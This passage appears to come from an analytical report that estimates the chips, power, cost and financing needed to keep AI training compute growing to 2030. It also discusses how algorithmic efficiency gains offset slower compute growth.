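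The starting values are approximate. If companies add 2.5 times as much capacity in 2026 as they did in 2025, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents. This is about 13 million B300s, which would draw 29 gigawatts with their servers and networks. TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Dividing this by the added capacity gives about $29,000 per H100-equivalent. The spending figure includes some equipment for other uses but leaves out smaller buyers.

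A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilization needs 32 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole world adds in 2026:

| Progress in chips to 2030 | Chips for the run | Power | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2 million | 9 GW | $310 billion |
| Halves | 5 million | 16 GW | $530 billion |
| Stops | 13 million | 28 GW | $920 billion |

The first row is close to the forecast by Pilz and colleagues, who extended their own trends to June 2030. They expected the leading machine to have 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, plus about $90 billion for the buildings.

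Any of these clusters could be paid for, because the run would use the chips for only three months. If the chips last five years, the run's share of the cost is a twentieth, or $15 billion to $46 billion before electricity and interest. For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Someone would still have to finance the whole cluster and find other uses for it during the remaining 57 months.

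The number of chips also looks sufficient. If worldwide spending stays at its 2026 level and chips stop improving, total sales would still reach about 185 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the run would need 17% of them. If chips keep improving, the total would be about 330 million and the run would need 10%. Epoch AI assumed one run could use 16% to 40%, so the first share is near the bottom of that range and the second is below it.

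Power is a harder problem. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, so the run would need nearly nine sites that size. Developers would have to start building most of them by late 2028, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

Keeping the world's new capacity growing 2.5x a year is a much more demanding goal, because annual additions would have to rise 39-fold between 2026 and 2030:

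| Progress in chips to 2030 | Chips added in 2030 | Power added in 2030 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 80 million | 350 GW | $13 trillion |
| Halves | 200 million | 640 GW | $22 trillion |
| Stops | 520 million | 1,100 GW | $37 trillion |

If speed per dollar instead keeps rising 1.49x a year, spending in 2030 would be about $8 trillion, still several percent of the world's economic output. The power needed is just as implausible. The Information cites a McKinsey projection that all the world's data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, less than half of what the first row would add in one year.

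The last row may overstate the cost. If chips stopped improving, they wouldn't become obsolete, so owners could spread the cost over more years. Competition might also push prices down once rivals caught up with Nvidia. But the chips would still need over a thousand gigawatts.

### What companies and lenders are funding

Planned spending for 2027 comes close to supporting the recent rate. TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion, an increase of about 60%. With speed per dollar rising 1.3x to 1.5x, new capacity would grow 2.1x to 2.4x. However, EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) notes that part of the increase reflects higher component prices, so capacity may grow less than this.

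The companies can't pay for such increases from their own earnings for long. The Decoder reports that capital spending at the five largest American cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. Spending growth of 70% a year, combined with 1.49x more computing per dollar each year, gives about 2.5x annual growth in computing. If spending and cash flow started out equal and kept growing at these rates for four years, cash flow would cover only about 27% of spending. Amazon's free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares.

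Lenders have supplied large sums so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys over 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, the supplier, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and most of this guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are repaid last. Other investors, with conditional support from Google, lent $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

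Together, these loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the upper figure of $50 billion given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Broadcom and the lenders want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in similar ways through 2028, which would take about $900 billion in loans at the same rate. By comparison, 2.5x growth would add about 150 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028, even if chips kept improving.

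Suppliers may reach the limit of what they can guarantee while lenders are still willing to lend. Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion under its guarantee for roughly the first gigawatt. If suppliers guaranteed 20 gigawatts on the same terms, they could owe nearly $600 billion, although the risk on each deal falls as the customer pays. Without further guarantees, lenders would have to rely more on the AI companies' own revenue and charge more for the risk.

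A slower buildout would still be large by past standards. McKinsey's projection involves nearly $7 trillion in total investment, according to The Information. If companies spent that much from 2027 to 2030, spending would grow about 25% a year, and new capacity would grow 1.6x to 1.9x a year if chips kept improving.

### Cheaper algorithms

AI models can keep improving quickly even if training compute grows more slowly, because better training methods get the same result with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that these methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2x to 6x. At 3x, increasing training compute 5x a year has the same effect as increasing it 15x with unchanged methods. If training compute grew only 2.5x a year, the effect would be 7.5x. Halving the annual growth factor for compute would therefore slow overall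 progress by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale.

Recent models fit this pattern. The record for training compute has grown slowly since Grok 4. Yet Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Progress in algorithms also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a shortage of computing power forced developers to run fewer experiments, better methods might arrive more slowly. Developers could avoid some of this slowdown by maintaining their experiments and making their final training runs smaller.
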